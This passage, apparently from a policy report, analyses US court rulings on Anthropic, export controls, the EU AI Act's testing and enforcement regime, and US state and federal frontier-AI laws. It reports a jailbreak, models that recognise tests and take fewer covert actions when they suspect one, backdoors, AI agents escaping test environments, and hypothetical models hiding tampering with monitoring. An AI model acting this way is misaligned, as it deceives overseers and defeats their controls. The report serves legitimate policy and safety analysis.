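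On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, as he had in the textile case. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority treated training restrictions into Claude as "manipulating" its design and operation. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on what a supplier does, regardless of motive.

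The majority also decided that the government could exclude Anthropic first and hear from it afterward, because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. The majority accepted Hegseth's finding that no milder measure would be enough, since reviewing Claude's uses system by system would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the sabotage mentioned in the same definition, because otherwise the government could label any contractor a supply-chain risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked.

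The table compares the two designations with the export-control letter.

| | Export-control letter | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | A possible jailbreak | Contract terms | Contract terms |
| Reasons given | None in the letter | Lin found no legitimate basis | Written determination, received 15 days after the notice |
| Route to court | *Ultra vires* and constitutional claims | Ordinary administrative law and constitutional claims | Direct petition to the D.C. Circuit |
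| Result | Lifted after 18 days | Struck down in August | Upheld in September |

### Why the results differed

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes. Section 3252 requires an adversary, and its language suggests hostile intent. Even the D.C. majority thought Lin had reasonably concluded that Anthropic acted in good faith. Section 4713 requires neither an adversary nor hostile intent. Lin also judged broader measures, including Hegseth's ban on any business with Anthropic, while the Washington case concerned removing Claude from the department's systems and contract work.

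But the courts read similar facts in opposite ways on free speech. Lin thought the department's continued interest in a contract suggested that it did not fear sabotage and was punishing criticism. The D.C. majority thought the department's willingness to do business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy suggested that it did not mind the criticism, and that only the contract terms had caused the break. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, but it is hard to see how both accounts of the government's motives can be right.

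Thayer (2026) defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* after it lost in California. He agreed with Lin that the phrase "national security" cannot end judicial review, but argued that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. Lawfare reports that the department's lawyers had raised a related concern at a July hearing, the possibility of undisclosed guardrails in Claude. An outside test might have helped settle that worry, but the D.C. majority did not require the department to try anything so detailed.

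Secret evidence played little visible part in either judgment. Lin relied on an undisputed record, and the most important fact in the Washington case, that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, came from the company. But the law behind the Washington case allows the government to show classified material to the judges alone. In a dispute over a dangerous capability, that material might be all of the government's evidence, and the developer would have to respond without reading it.

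Both cases continue. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's August judgment. For now, developers can take some comfort from Lin's willingness to examine officials' motives, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling is more worrying because the court treated built-in safety restrictions as possible grounds for exclusion. The Defense Department excluded Claude in March because Anthropic restricted it too much, whereas the Commerce Department withdrew Fable 5 in June because a user might get round its restrictions.

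### Has the government created a licensing system?

Critics from several political camps argue that the June measures amount to licensing without a statute. On the left, the Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that together the steps did, because officials set secret standards, choose who gets a model early, and decide when the public can have it. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The piece appeared on 26 June, when Fable 5 was still offline and OpenAI had just limited GPT-5.6.

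Officials' statements support the critics. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote after lifting the controls that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Kessler told the House that companies now knew his bureau had "tools" at its disposal if they did not follow the path in the executive order. Cato reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, expects the government to use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate".

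The administration answers that the scheme is voluntary, as Executive Order 14409 states, and that it issued the letter under a power Congress had already granted. Kessler defended the letter as the result of an independent risk assessment. He expected more rules on frontier models, though he told a Republican questioner that more regulation does not mean more national security. A defender could add that the June order worked fairly quickly, since the models were back in under three weeks with a filter that blocked the reported technique.

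This answer is stronger on legal authority than on whether the scheme is voluntary. Commerce may well have had the power to send the letter, and because courts review so little, it may never have to prove it. But a scheme is not very voluntary if officials point to export controls as the alternative. Commerce's letter to Anthropic required a licence for foreign users and, because the company could not separate them from Americans, in effect required one for everyone. GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence of compulsion, since OpenAI agreed to a request and no court or document has shown what would have happened if it had refused.

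Some of the critics would accept licensing in another form. Transformer thinks truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objects that this version came after release, with no formal test or agreed threshold. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have done the same to Mythos. Its main concern is that this administration has a history of punishing opponents and was already fighting Anthropic in court.

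### Published reasons, time limits and review

Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions and to require disclosure and access to the courts, with a possible congressional override. Just Security suggests that Commerce could, without a new law, publish guidance on the threat it saw, the steps that would remove it, and how likely other models are to have the same weakness.

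Reasons are easier to give when there is a standard to apply. Anthropic is drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it enables;
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. That low score is also a reason for caution, because the companies writing the standard have models that it would keep on the market. A government tester could use the same four criteria and publish its own scores without revealing the prompt.

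Time limits matter because courts move slowly compared with the pace of model releases. The export controls had no end date and lasted 18 days. In its suits over the contract, Anthropic waited 17 days for a first ruling in California and 30 days in Washington. It waited more than five months for a final judgment from either court. A developer in Anthropic's position in June could have won its case long after the order ended or, if the order had stayed in force, lost most of a model's commercial life while waiting.

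Suppose Congress let Commerce suspend a model for 14 days on written reasons and required a judge's approval for any longer suspension. Anthropic would have received the Amazon report on 12 June and could have filed its comparison tests before a hearing on 26 June. The judge would have needed technical help, and perhaps a closed session to discuss the jailbreak. Under a fixed deadline, a model with a serious flaw might return before anyone had repaired it. A short extension for an unfinished repair would reduce that risk, as long as the government had to explain what remained to be done.

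### Are model weights speech?

If publishing a model's weights is speech, the First Amendment may require such safeguards whether or not Congress enacts them. No court has settled the question, but an earlier dispute over encryption raised a similar one. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held by two votes to one that a mathematician could publish the source code of an encryption program without an export licence. The majority found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The rules also allowed no judicial review and set no firm deadline for a final answer, since internal appeals only had to be decided within a reasonable time. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding.

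Other courts have since agreed that source code can be speech. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software that unlocked DVDs, the appeals court in New York held that the government has more room to regulate what code does when a computer runs it. That distinction could weaken a claim that weights are speech. Programmers write source code for each other as well as for machines, while a training process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights, and no human can read them like a text. A developer could answer that the numbers reflect its choices about what the model should write. Cato argues more broadly that developing and using AI involves a great deal of protected expression.

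The June order did not stop anyone from publishing weights, since Anthropic keeps its weights secret. To argue that the order restricted speech, Anthropic would have had to rely on its right to offer the model's text or its users' right to read it. An order against a developer that releases its weights openly would test more directly whether a model is speech. A retaliation claim avoids that question, because it requires only that a developer spoke and that officials punished it for speaking. Lin ruled for Anthropic on that basis without having to decide whether any part of Claude was speech.

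## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The Commerce Department withdrew Fable 5 under a general export law, but the European Union has a law written for such models. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, investigate a general-purpose model, require changes to it or take it off the European market. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work.

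The strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a class that roughly matches frontier models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have such models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and asked that developers have a quick way to contest the presumption.

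Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. For models on the market before the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### From the developer's report to withdrawal

Under Article 55 of the Act, the developer must evaluate its model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. For signatories of the code, the deadline can be as short as two days if an incident affects critical infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Signatories also carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and report on it to the AI Office,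 but they do not need the office's approval to release the model. A developer that does not sign the code must show the Commission that it has another adequate means of complying.

These duties can also apply to models that a company keeps for itself. The Act does not normally cover a model that its developer builds into a purely internal system, as long as the system is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. METR had objected that a test triggered by public release misses internal models.

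The Commission can learn of dangers from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts as well as from developers' reports. The panel, described in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if a simple majority of members agree. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can use an alert to warn that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel must give facts and reasons, and can include information it gathered itself. The Commission can then decide whether to use its investigative powers.

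The mildest of those powers is a request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fine for a false or incomplete answer.

If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Article 92* of the Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do the testing. Under the *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, its procedural rules of July 2026, the Commission can demand the weights, the source code and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would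 record what the testers did. METR has similar access at Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it.

When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The rules do not automatically disqualify an expert with these ties. If they did, the Commission would struggle to use the organisations with the most experience of frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which both work under agreements with developers.

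After an investigation, the Commission can use Article 93 of the AI Act to ask the developer to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article doesn't require such a concern for these stronger measures, only that they be "necessary and appropriate".

The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power is the closest European equivalent to the American letter of June 2026, but it also requires initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The procedural rules do not limit how long such a measure can last.

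The Commission can fine a developer that refuses what Article 93 calls a "request". Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model.

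How often the Commission can test models itself will depend on its staff. In their 2025 statement, the lead drafters of the safety chapter recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people. They pointed out that Britain's AISI, which has no regulation to enforce, had recruited leading experts by paying more and hiring faster than governments usually do.

### When developers must use outside evaluators

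The code requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer can skip this if its model is about as safe as one that has already proved acceptable, or if it cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

The first exception depends on a comparison with a "safe reference model". According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the reference model must either have been on the market before the code appeared or have gone through the code's full risk assessment. The developer must also know the reference model in detail, which the code presumes for the developer's own earlier models. Because the two models need materially similar capabilities, a company can use its previous version as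 the reference for a small update, but should find the exception hard to use for a model much more capable than any before it.

The second exception could matter more for frontier models. Few organisations can test for biological risk or loss of control, and a developer that releases several models a year may well find all of these organisations busy.

An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and the developer does not control its conclusions. The definition does not mention control over publication. A contract like OpenAI's 2025 terms, which required testers to get approval before publishing, might therefore be compatible with the definition.

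The code gives evaluators at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The Future of Life Institute also lists the kinds of access they should have, which include:

- the model's written reasoning;
- versions of the model with the fewest safeguards;
- logits, the raw scores the model gives to each possible next word;
- activations, the internal values it computes while producing an answer;
- gradients, which indicate how a small change in those values or in the weights would alter the result.

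These are examples, and evaluators will not always get all of them. In general, access must be "appropriate", meaning suitable and necessary for assessing the risk. Developers can meet this requirement through best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative approach. The code defines best practice partly as what developers accept as the best available method, which gives them some influence over their own standard.

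### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make "appropriate" more precise. They matched each level to one of the code's three standards. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 (best practice) | AL2 (state of the art) | AL3 (more innovative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box: outputs, reasoning, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning, word probabilities, sampling settings | White-box: activations, gradients, unrestricted methods of retraining |
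| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, safeguards and their performance | Tool settings, detailed account of the developer's test methods | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suited to | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability when the release decision depends on the results |

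AL3 may also suit cases where secure tools can protect the developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues think that AL1 is the least a signatory can offer under the code and that developers could already provide AL2. Some recent tests gave evaluators far less time than AL1 calls for. AISI, for example, had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

A developer can offer different levels for different kinds of access. One that worries about revealing its training methods could offer deeper access to the model and less information about how it built the model. But one kind of access cannot fully replace another. An evaluator could read the whole training dataset and still miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. White-box methods have a better chance of finding one.

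The levels are a proposal, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the code leaves room for other readings. They judged current practice from public information, so developers may be giving some evaluators more access than Charnock and colleagues knew about. They placed white-box access beyond the state of the art because they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a model with secret weights.

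### Models that recognise tests

Four months later, Apollo Research argued in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that the state of the art had changed. It said evaluators could no longer judge the risk of losing control of a model from its outputs alone, because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. An evaluator who can read a model's written reasoning will detect this only if the model writes that it may be in a test.

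Apollo's clearest evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI on its o3 model. The researchers edited the model's reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions. Removing passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Apollo also cites Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, but probes of its activations found signs of unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. Another tool, which translates a model's internal activity into text, found such signs 16% of the time when the model had not mentioned a test.

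The o3 experiment is good evidence that suspicion of a test changes behaviour, at least in that model, but repeating it requires only the ability to edit a model's reasoning, not access to its activations. The case for access to activations depends more on Anthropic's results, which are only as reliable as the tools that produced them, since a probe can respond to something other than awareness of a test.

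Apollo wants evaluators to get activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect that a model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms. Some developers can also suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test, so that it behaves more as it would with real users. Apollo argues that if a developer does this in its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to do it too. Apollo would benefit from such a rule because it does this kind of testing, but a developer would find it difficult to argue that outsiders do not need a method its own staff rely on.

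The main objection is security. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone with access to activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of a model, possibly including its weights. Apollo suggests isolated test environments but leaves the technical details to future research. Charnock and colleagues add that some privacy tools are still too slow and cumbersome for wide use, so on-site work may be more practical for now.

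Apollo asks governments to issue guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access under the code. These would help evaluators negotiate for access, because a developer that offered only black-box access would have to explain why this fell below an official standard.

### How the Commission protects trade secrets

A developer that hands its weights or source code to the Commission has more legal protection than one that shares them with a private tester under contract. The Act binds the Commission to confidentiality. Outside experts must also commit to confidentiality, and the Commission must assess their security before appointing them.

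Secrets become harder to protect once the Commission opens proceedings, because the company under investigation has a right to see the evidence, some of which may come from competitors or customers. The Commission can ask whoever supplied a document to mark the confidential parts, justify each claim and provide a redacted version that briefly describes what each redaction covers. If the supplier does not, the Commission may treat the whole document as non-confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim of confidentiality, it must give the supplier a week to object. If the supplier objects, the Commission can still order disclosure in a reasoned decision, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

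The developer receives redacted copies of the documents cited in the Commission's findings. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the full file, but they cannot tell the developer what the redacted passages contain. An outside expert could therefore find that the Commission had misread a competitor's test results and challenge that reading, but could not explain the error to the developer's engineers. The expert has one week to ask for a version that the developer can see, and the Commission grants this only if the developer could not defend itself properly without it.

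In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from these outside advisers. Neither they nor the developer has a right to see internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. The procedural rules contain no separate process for classified evidence. If a national intelligence service supplied such evidence, the Commission might be able to withhold it from the developer under the exception for confidential information from public authorities, though it can disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach.

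### What a developer can do against a decision

Early in the process, a developer can object that an expert appointed by the Commission is not independent. If the developer proves this beyond doubt, the Commission may dismiss the expert but does not have to. The developer can also offer commitments to reduce a risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This may suit a developer that wants to avoid a long dispute, but the Commission can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks them.

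Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence, and can ask for more time. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that an earlier draft allowed only 14 days. The developer can see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings, so it must review the evidence and write its reply within that period.

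For decisions other than fines, *Article 94* (SpringLex, 2024) gives developers the rights in Article 18 of an older EU regulation on product safety checks. Under Article 18, an authority must give its reasons and normally hear the company before acting, allowing it at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

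In all these procedures, the developer replies to the institution that investigated it. For a full appeal, it has to go to the EU courts. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. The court can cancel, lower or raise a fine. For other decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model, judges examine whether the Commission acted lawfully and had adequate evidence.

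Anthropic would have had a much better chance of review under these rules than against the American export order, where it would have needed to show that officials had plainly exceeded their powers. But a lawsuit in the EU courts does not automatically suspend the decision, so the model would stay off the market during the case unless a judge granted interim relief.

### Can outsiders contest a decision not to act?

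Outsiders have far fewer rights than developers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about developers' duties only from downstream providers, which are companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them without a fine. The rules do not require a similar hearing if the Commission never opens proceedings.

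The public cannot use that channel. Individuals and organisations can submit a general form, but the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about these duties. Someone who works for a developer can use an anonymous whistleblower channel. A research group that thought a model was dangerous could write to the AI Office or try to persuade the scientific panel to issue an alert, but neither the letter nor the alert would oblige the Commission to investigate.

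Going to court would also be difficult. EU law generally lets a private party challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it affects that party directly and individually. A downstream provider might persuade a court that closing a case it had started met this test, but a member of the public who was only worried about a model almost certainly could not.

### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

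The Commission began using its new powers within about two months, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October 2026. On the panel's advice, the AI Office then asked Anthropic and OpenAI about their security, use of external evaluation and monitoring of how their models are used, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Both companies have signed the code.

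The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and had received their answers by 24 November. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether any affected European companies, and how the two developers have changed their risk assessments since.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would let the Commission work towards a fine, but opening them would not mean it had found either company at fault. They could also worsen relations with the United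 States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

The companies' best defence may be the Act's two exemptions for research. The first, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), covers models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", which is hard to apply to a commercial product. The second, which is more useful to the companies, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not apply to a model still in testing.

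A Commission official told Punto Informatico's source that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The policy is sensible because an escaped agent can do the same damage whether or not its developer has started selling it. But it is a less obvious reading of the Act, which mostly applies based on whether a model has been put on the market, not where its effects are felt. The Act excludes testing "in real world conditions" from its research exemption, but that phrase seems to describe deliberate trials, and the agents reached real systems by accident or by breaking out.

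Bloomberg's sources described another argument, that the incidents may show a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this, because it requires developers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The argument is strongest for a model that was already on sale, or that staff were using in their ordinary work, when it escaped. For an unreleased model still in testing, the Commission would have to persuade the EU courts that the escape itself was enough to bring the model under the Act.

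## Disclosure laws in California and New York, and the bills in Congress

California and New York also have laws on frontier models, but they rely mainly on disclosure. A developer has to publish its safety plans and tell officials about serious incidents. Neither law lets the state test a model or take a dangerous one off the market, as the European Commission can.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text with one that copies much of California's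 law word for word. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both laws cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

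### What developers must publish

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, reviews its safeguards before release or extensive internal use, and protects unreleased weights. It must also cover the risk that a model used internally circumvents the developer's oversight. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, lists the same topics but calls for a description "in detail".

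A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty in either state, which gives the framework some legal force. But the developer decides what to promise, so a company with a vague framework runs less legal risk than one that commits to a specific test before every release.

Both laws also require a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. The developer can include this summary in a system card published on the day of release, which leaves outsiders no time to check the claims before the public can use the model. Neither law requires a transparency report for a model that the developer uses only internally.

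Neither law requires outside testing. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties, but a developer whose framework made no firm commitment to use them could apparently comply by reporting that no outsider had tested the model. The laws also set no conditions for a tester's independence, access or time, all of which the European code covers. Tam writes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Illinois will go further than California and New York by requiring annual independent audits of compliance from 2028.

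Developers can redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Some supporting details were removed from METR's 2026 pilot report without any note, which a developer could not normally do in a document that these laws require. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a confidentiality clause in such a contract could keep some government test results out of a report.

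### What developers must tell officials

Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report a "critical safety incident", which both laws limit to four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
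- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

This definition leaves out some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, the theft would not count until someone got hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries, so it would probably qualify only if OpenAI's models had deceived the company in the way the last item describes.

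| | California (SB 53, as enacted) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury from an incident | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
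| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on safety incidents | No provision in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. They plan to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. California's legislature said that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

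In New York, a large developer must also file a statement naming its main owners and contacts before it develops, releases or operates a frontier model in the state, and must pay a share of the new office's costs. The office can fine it $1,000 a day for failing to file, after notice and a hearing. The office can also write rules that require further reporting, so New York's disclosure duties could grow without another vote in the legislature.

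The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, although fines for several violations could add up. The European maximum is at least €15 million. In both states only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a member of the public who spots a false safety claim has to persuade that office to act.

California's protection for whistleblowers may therefore matter more than its fines. A developer cannot punish an employee who works on safety incidents for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers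 must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported the problem monthly updates. But external testers are not among the listed recipients, so an OpenAI engineer who took a concern to Apollo's researchers would have to look for other legal protection.

### A serious flaw a week before release

Suppose a large developer plans to release a model on 15 March 2027, when both laws will be in force. On 8 March its staff find a jailbreak that gets the model to give expert-level help with a pathogen. Nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone, so neither state would treat this as a critical safety incident. The developer would not have to tell officials, outside testers or customers that week.

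The developer's own framework is the main constraint on releasing a model with a known jailbreak. If the framework rules out the release, going ahead would break both the California and New York laws. If the framework permits it, the developer must summarise the relevant assessment and its results by 15 March, but can leave out how the jailbreak works. It also must not make misleading public statements about the risk, unless it makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. If the developer cancels the release and keeps the model for its own staff, the public may never hear of the flaw, though officials might learn of it from the next summary on internal use.

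The deadlines matter for a different kind of flaw. Suppose staff find on 8 March that the model has been disabling part of the company's monitoring during ordinary work and hiding it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer must report this to New York by 11 March, four days before the release, and to California by 23 March, eight days after it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority by 9 March under either law. But if the model did the same thing in a test designed to elicit it, the developer would not have to report an incident.

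New York's officials would have a few days to ask questions, but neither state could use its law to stop the release. A safety employee in California could go to the attorney general on 8 March without waiting for the company's report.

A federal definition could cover more near misses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with a June 2026 discussion draft, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act. The draft's definition of an incident did not require actual harm, but it left out models that deceive their developers, so it might have covered stolen weights but missed the hidden tampering with monitoring.

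### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

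| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
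| How the government can block a model | Power to block a dangerous model | Refusing approval | Order from the commerce secretary |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, explains that the government would license competing private organisations to judge whether a developer had adequately reduced catastrophic risk, and could revoke the licences of those that did poor work. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that developers would also have to publish model cards and risk-management frameworks and report incidents, with duties varying by company size. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the July bill also allowed the government to suspend a model's development or release. Fathom supported the bill but wanted officials to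 be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

The July bill would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's office said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Her revised version would not override stronger state laws, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with her, has not formally joined it.

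Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In September, he had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies who could evaluate and report risks (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill would require approval before each advanced model is released, so late tests would delay the release. The government would need a deadline to stop an understaffed office from holding up a safe model indefinitely.

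The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, so it would cover the models that need no public report in California or New York. Its sponsors also want safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from developers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

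The draft would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Enforcing a limit on the pace of improvement would require a reliable way to measure it, but METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only very roughly.

### Should the government do the testing?

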